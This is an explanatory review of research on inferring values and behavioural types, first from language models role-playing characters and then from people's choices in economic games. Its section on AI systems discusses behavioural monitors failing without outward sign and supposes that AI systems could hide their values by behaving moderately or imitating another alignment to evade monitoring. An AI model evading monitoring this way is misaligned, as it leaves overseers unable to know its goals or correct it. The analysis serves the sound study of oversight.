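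The models had particular trouble with deceitful and manipulative characters, and often replaced scheming with open aggression. If Llama 3.1-8B does the same, that could help explain why Chaotic Evil was so much easier to recognise than the other two evil alignments, since crude aggression suits that label best. However, this evidence is indirect, because Yi and colleagues studied dialogue rather than choices in a game. Their raters were also language models, which may have had trouble judging villains themselves. They report that highly safety-trained models did particularly badly, but such models differ from others in many ways besides their safety training.

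Starace and Soule concede that they have not ruled out the objection and describe a test that could settle it. If safety training is responsible, evil characters should be harder to recognise when a model with weaker safety training plays them. They have not run this test because all the models they have tried went through safety training.

### The same classifiers with other players

The researchers tested whether their classifiers worked on other players without being retrained. Three more language models played all 36 profiles. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B are about the same size as the original player, and Meta's Llama 3.3-70B is much larger. The smaller two contributed 30 games per profile and the larger one 15, and all of these games passed the consistency check.

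| | Llama 3.1-8B (original) | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama 3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on moral alignment | 0.340 | 0.164 | 0.215 | 0.114 |
| Accuracy on motivation | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Share of wealth-seekers identified | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Share of explorers identified | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.94 |
| Share of players motivated by speed identified | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
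| Share of players seeking safety identified | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Average words per question | 14.2 | 22.8 | 18.2 | 40.5 |

Accuracy on moral alignment fell to chance only for Llama 3.3-70B, although Starace and Soule write that it did so for all three models. The classifier labelled 99% of Llama's games Lawful Good, so its 11.4% accuracy reflects the share of players who were Lawful Good. With about 1,080 games each from Qwen and Mistral, chance alone would rarely produce an accuracy above 13%. Accuracy was higher than that for both models, and Mistral's 21.5% is nearly twice the chance level of 11.1%. The classifier's ability to detect alignment therefore carried over to these two models, but only weakly. If the errors were evenly spread, 21.5% accuracy would amount to 0.06 bits of information about alignment, compared with 0.27 bits for 34%.

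Motivation held up better, but accuracy was no longer near-perfect. The classifier still found almost every wealth-seeker, but it missed at least 79% of the players seeking safety. The result for wealth may be less impressive than it looks, because the table gives only recall. If the classifier often labelled the safety-seekers it missed as wealth-seekers, that label would be weak evidence of a player's motivation. Starace and Soule do not publish the full confusion matrices for these games, so the label's precision is unknown.

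They checked that the drop was not a technical fault. New games by the original model, processed in the same way, produced a normal spread of labels and perfect accuracy on motivation. They attribute the drop to differences in how the models word their questions, which the classifiers read. Llama 3.3-70B's questions are nearly three times as long as the original model's, and a simple test could distinguish the two sets almost without error. Another language model, judging without knowing which model had played, rated Llama 3.3-70B among the most faithful to its assigned characters. That judgement rests on only 12 examples per model, but it suggests that the larger model had not simply played worse.

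The wording explains the results for moral alignment quite well. Mistral's questions were the most like the original player's and its accuracy was the highest, while Llama 3.3-70B's questions were the least similar and its accuracy was the lowest. For motivation, however, Llama 3.3-70B had the highest accuracy despite its unfamiliar wording, so the models must also have differed in some other way that affected accuracy. Retraining the classifiers without the questions would help to separate the effect of wording from that of conduct. This would probably reduce accuracy very little, because the questions had not improved the recurrent network's accuracy on moral alignment.

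The test shows how well two particular classifiers transfer to unfamiliar players, not how recognisable those players are. A classifier trained on games by Llama 3.3-70B might do better or worse than 34%, but no one has measured this.

### A simulation in which moral types are easy to recognise

Moral categories are sometimes easier to recover than this. In *Why Are We Moral?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) simulated a society of hunter-gatherers to study which moral types survive. Each run began with eight players, two of each type. They could gather plants, hunt, talk, share their health points, rob, fight and have children, who inherited the parent's moral type. Players died when their health ran out or they reached age 20, and a run lasted up to 80 steps.

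The four types differ in whom they care about:

- *universal* players care about everyone, including people who exploit them;
- *reciprocal* players care about those who would care about them in return;
- *kin-focused* players care only about their relatives;
- *selfish* players care about nobody, including their own children.

The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5 judge each player's type to check that the players acted as instructed. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, Alibaba's Qwen-3.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.5 took turns as the players. The following confusion matrices are averages over eight runs with each model.

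| Model playing | True type | Judged universal | Judged reciprocal | Judged kin-focused | Judged selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Universal | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| | Reciprocal | 0.04 | 0.87 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| | Kin-focused | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| | Selfish | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.91 |
| Qwen-3.5 | Universal | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| | Reciprocal | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
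| | Kin-focused | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| | Selfish | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.90 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | Universal | 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| | Reciprocal | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| | Kin-focused | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| | Selfish | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.92 |

The judge gave a probability for each type, so 0.88 is apparently the average probability it assigned to the right answer, not the share of players it identified. If the overall figure of 0.89 for GPT-5-mini were an ordinary accuracy with evenly spread errors, it would amount to 1.33 of the 2.00 bits available, or 66%. Starace and Soule recovered 16% of the information on moral alignment, so the smaller number of categories can't explain the difference. The errors in these tables also have little structure. Zhou and colleagues say that the judge tended to confuse reciprocal players with kin-focused ones, but it was slightly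 more likely to mistake reciprocal players for selfish ones.

Zhou and colleagues say the judge inferred players' types from observed behaviour, but they don't print its instructions or specify the record it received, so it isn't clear what it could see. Behaviour in this game includes messages, which can reveal players' reasons as well as their acts. In one run, a reciprocal player told others that two selfish players were threats and should be eliminated. The simulation also stores each player's private reasoning and notes on how to treat the other types. If any of this reached the judge, its task was much easier than that of Starace and Soule's classifiers, which received the players' questions but not their justifications.

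Even if the judge saw only acts, its task differed in other ways. Zhou and colleagues told their simulated players how to behave. Universal players were never to rob or fight, not even in retaliation, while kin-focused ones could rob, attack or kill outsiders if it helped the family. "Rob" and "fight" are also commands in the game, and in practice only selfish players robbed, so a single robbery identified a player as selfish. Starace and Soule specified motivations in a similar way, and the accuracy here is closer to what they found for motivations. The comparison supports the suspicion that their results depend on how explicitly the prompt describes each category.

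The categories are also easier to observe than the nine moral alignments, which often differ only in the reason for the same act. A player who shares food with a cousin but refuses a starving stranger has shown whom they care about. Relatives, allies and outsiders live together in the simulated society, and sharing reduces the giver's health, so players face real choices about whom to help.

The judge's score also depended a good deal on how well the players performed their roles. Zhou and colleagues' players kept long-term notes on everyone they dealt with, made plans and checked each decision against their assigned type before acting. The score fell from 0.89 to 0.78 without the notes, and to 0.67 without any of these aids. Rewording the prompts lowered it by only two or three points. The moral types and the game had not changed, so the 22-point drop came from players who were less consistent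 or less competent in their roles. The players in the dungeon had a memory of seven turns and ran on a smaller model, and some of their apparent ambiguity may come from the same weakness.

The judge was much less sensitive to which model was playing. Its score stayed between 0.86 and 0.89 for models from three different companies, whereas Starace and Soule's classifiers lost much of their accuracy when the player changed. The classifiers had learned each category from one model's games, but GPT-5 had a general understanding of selfishness and family loyalty before it judged any. Testing GPT-5 on the records of the dungeon games would show how much of the 34% is due to the classifier, but neither team has published such a test.

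The simulated players themselves found it harder to recognise one another's types. They could see these types in the standard setting, but when Zhou and colleagues hid them, reciprocal players sometimes mistook cooperative players for selfish ones, and kin-focused players seemed generous until others noticed that only relatives benefited. Selfish families survived about 30 steps longer than when their type was visible. The other players eventually stopped hunting with them, but only after selfish players had passed up enough chances to share.

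### What follows for AI systems

Starace and Soule present their results as a warning about behavioural monitoring, the practice of judging from an AI system's actions whether its goals and values are acceptable. They expect monitoring to reveal what a system pursues but not the standards it uses to interpret its goals. Systems might also hide in the neutral zone by behaving so moderately that nobody can tell what they value.

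Starace and Soule write that near-perfect accuracy on motivation "effectively constrains agent goals", but the transfer test undermines this reassuring claim. The classifier was that accurate only on the model it was trained on. With other models, it missed most of the players seeking safety. A monitor that must be retrained on labelled examples from every new system offers much less assurance, particularly since nobody has such labels for a system's real goals.

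The warning about hiding goes beyond the evidence. The researchers told every player to stay true to its character, and none had a reason to deceive an observer. A player that deliberately imitated another moral alignment would probably be harder to classify, as the researchers suggest, but the experiment doesn't measure how much harder. They have nevertheless withheld their training code in case it helps systems evade monitoring, which makes the results harder for others to check.

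The experiment also doesn't support the researchers' claim that training on human feedback can shape what a system pursues but not how it interprets its objectives. It involved no such training, and training may be able to change something even if a classifier can't infer it from behaviour. Their own data are evidence against this claim. If safety training is why a Chaotic Evil character protects prisoners, then training has influenced the kind of moral conduct that they say it can't reliably shape.

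The best-supported conclusion is that a monitor can fail without any outward sign. A third of the characters played by Llama 3.3-70B were evil, but the classifier labelled almost all of them Lawful Good, so someone relying on its output would have thought nearly every character was good.

None of this reveals the values of the language models themselves, or which character, if any, a model resembles when nobody has given it a role. The same copy of Llama 3.1-8B played all 36 profiles, so a correct guess identifies the character that the researchers assigned. Zhou and colleagues similarly describe the behaviour of individual players in their simulation as instruction-following. Role-play can still show whether an observer can distinguish two known characters, and how this depends on the game and the performance.

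Behaviour that persists in every role is somewhat better evidence. If a model protects prisoners whether it plays a saint, a merchant or a villain, the tendency probably comes from the model rather than the role. But it could reflect something like concern for prisoners, a trained reluctance to write about cruelty, or poor skill at playing roles.

Asking the model directly doesn't provide a reliable ground truth either, because its answers change with what it has just been doing. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) gave four language models yes-or-no questionnaires on 12 traits before and after they played games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying a partner but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. In each of five rounds, three players talked and then made their choices.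 When all three were given the same neutral instructions to be competitive, Llama-3.3-70B's share of agreeable answers fell by 17 percentage points after the game. When one opponent was told to lie and win at any cost and the other to value cooperation, it fell by 32 points.

The direction of the change depended on the model. After playing, DeepSeek-V3.2 agreed more with manipulative statements and Qwen2.5-72B agreed less. gpt-oss-120b became more favourable to cooperation on four of the six prosocial traits, so the general claim that play makes models more antisocial is too strong. Repeating the original instructions at every turn made Llama-3.3-70B's answers still less agreeable, by 46 points. Adding statements typical of its pre-game traits limited the drop to 6 points. Chang and colleagues measured what the models said about themselves but did not test whether those statements predicted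 their decisions to cooperate or betray.

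## Can people be sorted into types from their choices in economic games?

Economists and psychologists infer people's values by simplifying a game until only a few motives could explain each choice, often using real money so that generosity costs the player something. This lets them separate people who give weight to others' payoffs from people who mostly don't, and people who cooperate when others do from people who never cooperate. Finer types depend heavily on the researchers' questions and statistical model. Averages over many choices are much more reliable than single choices.

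### Four games

- In the *dictator game*, one player receives a sum of money and decides how much of it to give to a stranger. The stranger has no say.
- In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes a division of a sum and the other accepts or rejects it. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing.
- In the *trust game*, an investor sends any part of a sum to a trustee, and the experimenter triples it on the way. The trustee then decides how much to send back.
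- In the *public goods game*, each member of a group decides how much of their own money to put into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally among all members. The group earns most if everyone contributes everything, but each member earns more by contributing nothing, whatever the others do.

The dictator has nothing to gain from generosity, but players in other roles may. In the ultimatum game, a player may make a fair offer for fear of rejection. In the trust game, an investor may send money in the hope of a profit, and a trustee who expects another round may return money to attract a larger investment. Researchers therefore try not to rely on one choice. They vary how much money a player must give up to benefit someone else, ask what the player would do in several situations, or fit a model to the player's choices over a series of rounds.

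### Six choices and an angle

In the slider measure of social value orientation, each of the six questions resembles the dictator's choice, but the price of generosity differs. In one question, the chooser can give the other person up to 70 extra points for free. In another, every point for the other person costs the chooser a point. Murphy and colleagues calculate a respondent's angle as follows:

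angle = arctan [(average for other − 50) / (average for self − 50)]

Subtracting 50 from each average moves the origin to the point where each person gets 50, the centre of the circle on which the ideal types lie. The angle then determines the category.

| Category | Angle |
|---|---|
| Altruist | above 57.15° |
| Prosocial | 22.45° to 57.15° |
| Individualist | −12.04° to 22.45° |
| Competitor | below −12.04° |

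Suppose a respondent called Maria makes the following choices. The first number in each pair is for her and the second is for the other person.

| Question | One end of the range | Other end | Maria's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 / 85 | 85 / 15 | 85 / 85 |
| 2 | 85 / 15 | 100 / 50 | 100 / 50 |
| 3 | 50 / 100 | 85 / 85 | 85 / 85 |
| 4 | 50 / 100 | 85 / 15 | 71 / 49 |
| 5 | 100 / 50 | 50 / 100 | 90 / 60 |
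| 6 | 100 / 50 | 85 / 85 | 91 / 71 |

Maria keeps 87 points on average and gives 66.7. Subtracting 50 from each leaves 37 and 16.7, and dividing the second by the first gives 0.45. The arctangent of 0.45 is 24.2 degrees, so Maria is prosocial. If she had kept all 100 points in the fifth question, her angle would have been 21.2 degrees and she would have been an individualist.

Murphy and colleagues placed each cut-off halfway between the scores of neighbouring ideal types. A perfectly consistent individualist scores at most 7.82 degrees and a perfectly consistent prosocial person at least 37.09, so the cut-off between them is 22.45. The cut-off therefore comes from the geometry of the six questions, not from a gap in people's actual scores.

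Even so, the scores do form clusters. *Assessing the test-retest reliability of the social value orientation slider measure* (de Matos Fernandes, Bakker and Dijkstra, 2022) reports results from a random subset of a representative Dutch panel who took the measure every month for six months. Their scores peaked near 8 and 35 degrees, which are the scores people get by consistently choosing individualist or prosocial options, respectively. This is reasonable evidence for two groups, though many people fall between them.

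There is much less evidence for altruists and competitors. No monthly survey found more than one competitor or four altruists among its 300 to 400 usable respondents. The questions may contribute to this, because a perfect competitor scores −16.26 degrees, barely past the cut-off. An otherwise perfect competitor who let the other person have 50 points instead of 15 in the first question would score −8.3 and count as an individualist. However, the Triple Dominance Measure, which doesn't use angles, also classified only 2 to 3% of Murphy and colleagues' 56 students as competitors.

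The slider measure also assigns a type to people who answer carelessly. Someone whose choices average out at the middle of every range scores 22.6 degrees, almost exactly on the boundary between individualist and prosocial. *Comparing the Slider Measure of Social Value Orientation with Its Main Alternatives* confirms that random answers fall unevenly across the slider's categories. De Matos Fernandes and colleagues excluded about 14% of responses because the choices were too inconsistent to interpret.

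Across the three instruments that Murphy and colleagues compared, about 59% of people were prosocial and 35% individualist. Nine more questions divided the prosocial group further by having people choose between equal shares and the largest total. Of 79 consistently prosocial people, 54% were closer to preferring equality and 45% to preferring the largest total, though many fell in between.

### What people would do if others gave more

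A player who contributes nothing in a public goods game may be selfish, or may expect everyone else to be selfish. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, avoided this ambiguity by asking people how much they would contribute for each average contribution by the others. Each person's answers form a *contribution schedule*. The schedules below are invented examples for a game in which each player has 20 tokens.

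| Average contribution of the others | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free rider | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Perfect conditional cooperator | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Imperfect conditional cooperator | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A free rider contributes nothing however much others contribute, while a conditional cooperator contributes more when others do. If the others contribute nothing, both contribute nothing, so an observer who saw only that situation couldn't tell them apart. Fischbacher and colleagues classified a third of their participants as free riders and half as conditional cooperators. The rest had some other pattern or none.

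Schedules can also reveal a preference that is hard to see in ordinary play. Contributions usually fall when a group plays repeatedly, and *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) traces the decline to people who want to contribute somewhat less than others do. Suppose everyone contributes 60% of the others' average contribution in the previous round. If they start at 10 tokens each, their contributions fall to 6, then 3.6, then about 2. By the fourth round, an observer might mistake them all for free riders, although their schedules have not changed.

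The two main types, conditional cooperators and free riders, have replicated well. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, combined 17 replications covering more than 7,000 people and again found that conditional cooperation was the most common pattern and free riding was frequent. Researchers had not always used the same criteria to identify the types, so Thöni and Volk refined the definitions before combining the data. The remaining types seem to vary more between populations. According to FORRT's *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, an entry in an online record of replications, Herrmann and Thöni found about as many conditional cooperators in Russia as in Switzerland, but a different mix of other types.

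The number of types also depends on how many answers the game allows. *Conditional cooperation* (2023), a study of whether types are stable across games, uses a game in which two players each send or keep. Both earn 20 if both send and 10 if both keep. If only one sends, the sender earns 0 and the other earns 30. Participants choose a reply to each possible move by the first player, so there are four possible strategies.

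| Type | Reply if the first player sends | Reply if the first player keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Altruist | Send | Send |
| Conditional cooperator | Send | Keep |
| Free rider | Keep | Keep |
| Mismatcher | Keep | Send |

Everyone fits one of these types because the game allows no other pattern of choices. Someone who wants to give 60% as much as others do can't do so here, and will look like either a conditional cooperator or a free rider.

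### Guilt, envy and thinking ahead

These types describe what people do. To estimate what they want, economists write down a *utility function*, a formula for how much a person values an outcome, and look for the version that best fits the choices. A common formula, which Ray, King-Casas and colleagues (2008), in *Bayesian Model of Behaviour in Economic Games*, use for the trust game, is

U = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0)

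where x is the person's own payoff and y is the other person's. The parameter α measures the dislike of being behind, which the researchers loosely call envy. The parameter β measures the dislike of being ahead, which they call guilt.

The formula gives one explanation of conditional cooperation. In the game of sending and keeping, a player whose partner has sent gets 20 by sending and 30 − 30β by keeping, so the player should send if β is above one-third. If the partner has kept, sending yields 0 − 30α and keeping yields 10, so the player should keep. A player with enough guilt therefore behaves like a conditional cooperator, even without any wish to reward kindness or punish selfishness. Classifying someone as a conditional cooperator therefore doesn't show whether they value equality or reciprocity.

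Ray and colleagues applied the formula to about 200 people who had played ten rounds of the trust game in pairs, with the investor receiving $20 each round. When a trustee who is ahead returns a dollar, the trustee loses one dollar and the gap narrows by two, so returning it is worthwhile for its own sake only if β is above one-half. The researchers allowed two values of β for trustees, 0.3 for uncooperative and 0.7 for cooperative. They treated every investor as purely selfish and did not classify anyone by envy, although the formula includes it.

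With ten rounds, though, even a selfish trustee has a reason to return money early. In one simulated game, the investor sent $15 and an uncooperative trustee returned $30. The investor's estimated probability that the trustee was cooperative rose from 50% to about 75%, and the investor then sent the full $20. After that, the trustee returned less. To allow for such tactics, the model gives each player a level of strategic reasoning from 0 to 2. A player at level 1 or 2 assumes that the partner reasons one level lower.

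The model gives the probability of a pair's actual moves under each combination of guilt, reasoning and initial beliefs. Ray and colleagues assigned each pair to the most probable combination. They classified 48% of trustees as cooperative among 48 pairs who played anonymously, and 30% among 54 pairs who had met. With so few pairs, the difference could easily be due to chance, and it would be odd if meeting someone made people less cooperative.

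The researchers also tested the method on 450 simulated pairs whose true types they knew, including trustees with values of β other than 0.3 and 0.7. The method correctly separated cooperative from uncooperative trustees but tended to overestimate how strategically they reasoned. It often mistook uncooperative trustees at level 1 for level 2, because trustees at both levels return generous amounts to encourage investment.

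However, the simulated players followed the same kind of model that the researchers used to classify them. The test shows that the method can recover types when players fit its assumptions, but human players may not. The method also has no category for people who play in some other way, so it gives them the nearest label. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that other models might describe the data as well.

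### Letting the data choose the types

Researchers can also estimate the types from the choices instead of defining them in advance. A *mixture model* assumes that the population contains a certain number of groups, each with its own typical behaviour. A computer estimates how each group behaves, how large it is and how likely each person is to belong to it. This last estimate uses the same calculation as the ideal observer's for moral alignments, but starts from the group sizes instead of equal probabilities. Suppose 60% of people are sharers, who share in 80% of games, and 40% are keepers, who share in 20%. Someone who shares in three games out of four then has a 96% probability of being a sharer. In practice, the computer also has to estimate the group sizes and sharing rates, and the researcher has to choose the number of groups.

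Safra, Lettinga and colleagues (2022), in *Variability in repeated economic games*, used such a model to look for groups whose trust changed in different ways over time. In ten sessions over three weeks, 154 British participants rated their willingness to play the investor in trust games. Their partners were computer programs, as they knew, with a stated chance of sharing the proceeds. The researchers settled on four groups:

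- 96 people whose willingness slowly fell;
- 50 people whose willingness rose;
- 7 people whose willingness fell steeply;
- 1 person who was hardly ever willing to play.

The model gave the members of each group an average probability of at least 88% of belonging to it. These probabilities assume that there are four groups, so they are not strong evidence for four types. The researchers also compared models with different numbers of groups, using a measure of fit that penalises complexity. Four groups scored 3,418.1 and a single group scored 3,419.7, where lower is better. A difference of less than two points is usually considered negligible, so a single population of people who vary by degrees fits the data almost as well.

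A mixture model can assign people to groups with high probability even though the groups may not exist. The evidence for a type is more convincing if the type reappears in new samples and under different methods. Conditional cooperators and free riders do, as does the broad division between prosocial people and individualists. Gächter (2007), in *Conditional Cooperation*, concludes from such evidence that there are types of players.

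A person's type in one game still only modestly predicts their behaviour in another. Murphy and colleagues had 100 people complete the slider measure and then play a prisoner's dilemma once. The correlation between their angles and their choices was 0.24, so the angle accounted for about 6% of the variation in choices. This is to be expected because many people cooperate only if they think their partner will, so a prosocial person who expects betrayal may well betray.

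### How stable are a person's choices?

If a type reflects lasting values, people should make similar choices when they play again. De Matos Fernandes and colleagues collected earlier results on this for the slider measure, and *Assessing three altruism facets by economic games and self-report* (Binder, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) cites two such results for economic games.

| Measure | Time between tests | Number of people | Correlation |
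|---|---|---|---|
| Slider | about 1 hour | 124 | 0.72 |
| Slider | 1 week | 872 | 0.79 |
| Slider (Murphy and colleagues) | 1 week | 46 | 0.92 |
| Slider, without payment for choices | 1 week | 155 | 0.75 |
| Slider, with payment for choices | 1 week | 62 | 0.35 |
| Slider | 3 months | 86 | 0.60 |
| Slider (de Matos Fernandes and colleagues) | 1 to 5 months | 495 at the start | 0.66 to 0.84 |
| Economic games | 6 weeks | | 0.57 to 0.63 |
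| Economic games | 124 days | | 0.36 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.6 means that someone who is more generous than most people the first time has about a 70% chance of being so again. With a correlation of 0.36, the chance is about 62%, and with no correlation it would be 50%. Binder and colleagues conclude that the games are too unreliable for diagnosing individuals but still useful for comparing groups.

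Most of the instability in slider scores is probably noise, because people's values are unlikely to change much in an hour, yet the correlation between tests an hour apart was no higher than between tests several months apart in the Dutch sample. Payment may also affect stability, since the one-week correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.35 when the choices involved real money. But the paid group was small, and Murphy and colleagues found the highest correlation when some of the choices were paid out by lottery. The Dutch respondents made hypothetical choices, so their stability may not carry over to decisions involving real money.

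People's categories are less stable than they look. On average, 88% of the Dutch respondents kept their category from one month to the next, but so many were prosocial that nearly 60% would have kept theirs by chance. People near the boundary between categories were the most likely to switch, so de Matos Fernandes and colleagues recommend using the angle itself instead of the category.

Individual decisions are far less reliable than averages. Safra and colleagues report a reliability of 0.11 for single decisions in their trust games, meaning that lasting differences between people accounted for only 11% of the variation once they had allowed for the stakes and the odds. (Their printed formula uses π² where the standard one has π²/3. If they used it as printed, the standard formula would give about 0.27, which is still low.) Answers to three survey questions on trust correlated at 0.62 between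 the first and last sessions, but this comparison favours the survey because its score is an average of three answers, while the 0.11 is for one decision.

If the variation in single decisions is independent noise, the reliability of an average of n decisions is

n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where r is the reliability of one decision. With r at 0.11, an average of 16 decisions has a reliability of 0.66, and an average of 160 has 0.95. In reality, a participant's mood may influence a whole session, so 16 games played in one sitting would tell us less than this. But the calculation helps to explain why averaging over all ten sessions brought the games hardly any closer to the survey answers than the first session alone did. The first session already contained 16 decisions. An observer who wants to know how trusting someone is should watch many choices, preferably on different days.

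### Givers, punishers and people who speak up

Even a stable measure of generosity may miss other ways of acting for the benefit of others. Earlier studies had found that people who give money away in games are often not the people who pay to punish unfairness. Binder and colleagues tested whether three forms of altruism were distinct, and whether people's descriptions of their own behaviour matched what they did in games. (How such choices relate to broader values is a separate question.)

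The researchers pooled 22 studies, in which 5,806 Germans and Americans answered questions about how often they help others, punish people who exploit a group, and confront people in power. In six of the studies, 1,843 of them also played games:

- They could share about $10.70 in a dictator game, as a measure of helping.
- They could pay to reduce the earnings of someone who had contributed too little in a public goods game, as a measure of punishment. Some participants could also reject an offer of $2.90 out of $9.50 in an ultimatum game, or state the lowest offer they would accept.
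- They watched a powerful player take money from others, and could send that player a message of protest at the risk of losing their own payout. This measured moral courage.

The other players in these studies did not exist. Participants in half of the studies knew this while playing, and those in the other half learned it afterwards. Believing that the other players were real made a detectable difference only to the lowest offer participants would accept.

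People who scored one standard deviation higher on self-reported helping had five times the odds of sharing anything. For a person with average scores, that would raise the probability of sharing from about 77% to 94%. Among people who shared, those with the higher helping score gave 40% more. A higher score on moral courage was associated with twice the odds of protesting. Neither score predicted behaviour in the games meant to measure other forms of altruism, which supports the view that helping and moral courage are distinct.

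Punishers were harder to identify. People who described themselves as punishers demanded slightly higher offers in the ultimatum game, but they were no more likely to reject the unfair offer or to pay to punish anyone in the public goods game. Binder and colleagues suggest that people may be reluctant to admit to the behaviour described in the questions because it sounds hostile. They also consider the possibility that anonymous, costly punishment of this kind hardly exists outside the laboratory. If so, a "punisher" type may exist only because the games offer punishment as an option.

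The successful predictions are also weaker for individuals than the odds suggest. The model correctly predicted whether someone would share 71% of the time, but about 70% of participants shared, so guessing that everyone would share would have been almost as accurate. Self-reported helping correlated with the amount shared at 0.27, and moral courage with protest at 0.24. The questionnaire scores for the three forms of altruism correlated more strongly with one another, at 0.33 to 0.63, than with behaviour in the matching games, although only the correlations between questionnaire scores were corrected for measurement error.

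## Do choices in economic games match the values people report?

Choices in economic games partly match the values people report. People who rate power as important tend to give strangers less, while those who rate universalism or benevolence as important tend to give more. These links are weak, and several of Schwartz's ten values seem unrelated to how people divide money.

### Three ways to divide a few shekels

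*Value Priorities and Behavior* (Schwartz, 1996) describes an experiment with 90 students at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. The students rated 56 values from −1 ("opposed to my values") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). Each then chose one of three ways to divide real money with an unidentified member of their group.

| Choice | Shekels for oneself | Shekels for the other |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 2.5 | 2 |
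| Competitive | 2.5 | 0 |
| Individualist | 3 | 1 |

A student who cooperated gave up half a shekel compared with the individualist option. Schwartz predicted that benevolence would correlate most positively with cooperating, and that the correlations would fall in both directions around his circle of values, to their lowest at power. The results matched his prediction. Benevolence correlated with cooperation at 0.38, universalism at 0.32 and power at −0.37, while the other seven values were between −0.19 and 0.12.

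With 90 people, chance alone often produces correlations of up to about 0.2 in either direction, so only three of the ten links can be distinguished from chance on their own. The order of the values around the circle is additional evidence, since chance would have scattered them. Together, the six values that Schwartz thought relevant accounted for 28% of the variation in choices. Fitting six predictors to 90 people overstates how much they explain, and the usual correction lowers the figure to about 23%.

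Schwartz also split the students at the median on benevolence and on power. Among those high on benevolence and low on power, 87% cooperated, compared with 35 to 43% in the other three groups. Benevolence made little difference among students who scored high on power. This fits his view that people act on trade-offs between values, and that a single value may have little influence until it conflicts with another.

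The 87% is the share of students high on benevolence and low on power who cooperated, but an observer of a game has to infer values from choices. Schwartz's group sizes imply that 49 of the 89 students cooperated, and that 26 of those 49 were high on benevolence and low on power. Seeing a student cooperate therefore raises the probability that they have this profile from 34% to 53%. Seeing a student refuse lowers it to 10%, because only four of the 40 who refused had the profile.

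### The same pattern in other games

*Values, self and other-regarding behavior in the dictator game* (Tao and Au, 2014) examined five values in 257 students. Students who rated universalism and benevolence highly gave more, those who rated power and achievement highly gave less, and hedonism made no clear difference.

In *To compete or to cooperate?*, Sagiv, Sverdlik and Schwarz (2011) had students play games in which they could contribute to charity. In a version for pairs, which the researchers presented as a matter of cooperation, the 46 students' contributions rose with universalism, benevolence and tradition, and fell with power, achievement and hedonism. In a group version with 81 students, cooperation again rose with benevolence and fell with power. Sagiv and colleagues argue that values affect how players see the game. Someone who cares about the charity gains something from contributing,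 so a different choice looks best to them than to someone who cares about winning.

*Relationships between personal human values and social value orientation* (Nezlek, 2024) surveyed a much larger sample of 1,655 American students. They made the nine choices of the Triple Dominance Measure, with hypothetical points, and answered a short questionnaire on Schwartz's values. The measure classed 69.5% as prosocial, 23.0% as individualists and 7.4% as competitors. Individualists and competitors did not differ significantly on any value, so the table below combines them as "self-interested" and shows the gap between them and prosocial students in standard deviations, calculated from Nezlek's averages. The last column relies on his summary of the earlier experiments.

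| Value | Correlation with cooperating (Schwartz) | Prosocial minus self-interested (Nezlek) | Dictator and charity games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | 0.32 | 0.42 | More giving |
| Benevolence | 0.38 | 0.29 | More giving |
| Conformity | 0.12 | 0.19 | No link in the paired charity game |
| Tradition | near 0 | 0.05 | More giving in the paired charity game |
| Self-direction | near 0 | 0.00 | |
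| Stimulation | near 0 | −0.09 | |
| Security | near 0 | −0.11 | |
| Hedonism | about −0.2 | −0.20 | Less giving in the paired charity game, no link in the dictator game |
| Achievement | about −0.2 | −0.22 | Less giving |
| Power | −0.37 | −0.44 | Less giving |

The two columns use different scales but rank the values in much the same order, even though one experiment involved real shekels and the other imaginary points. Universalism, benevolence, power and achievement are linked to giving in every type of game here. Conformity and hedonism probably have small links that only a large sample can detect reliably. Tradition was linked to giving in one sample of 46 students, but Nezlek found no such link in a sample of 1,655. Security, self-direction and stimulation have shown no reliable link to giving.

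Heilman and Kusev's smaller study fits this pattern but adds little to it. They gave the slider measure to 63 adults, again without real money. Self-transcendence, which combines universalism and benevolence, correlated with the angle at 0.26, but with so few people the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.48. Self-enhancement correlated at −0.19, which was not statistically significant, though the sample was too small to rule out a link as strong as Nezlek's. The paper prints a correlation of 0.78 for conservation but treats it as non-significant, so the number must be a misprint. No value distinguished prosocial people who preferred equal shares from those who preferred the largest total.

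How well values predict choices also depends on the player's role. *Personal Values and Pro-Social Behaviour in Strategic Interactions* (Lönnqvist, Wichardt and colleagues, 2013) pooled 41 samples with 1,289 people from China, Finland, Germany, Israel and the West Bank, all playing for real money. Because 39 of the samples were unpublished, journals' preference for positive results is unlikely to have shaped the findings. Values, particularly universalism, predicted cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and how much trustees returned in the trust game. They did not predict how much investors sent in the trust game, or what people offered and accepted in the ultimatum game.

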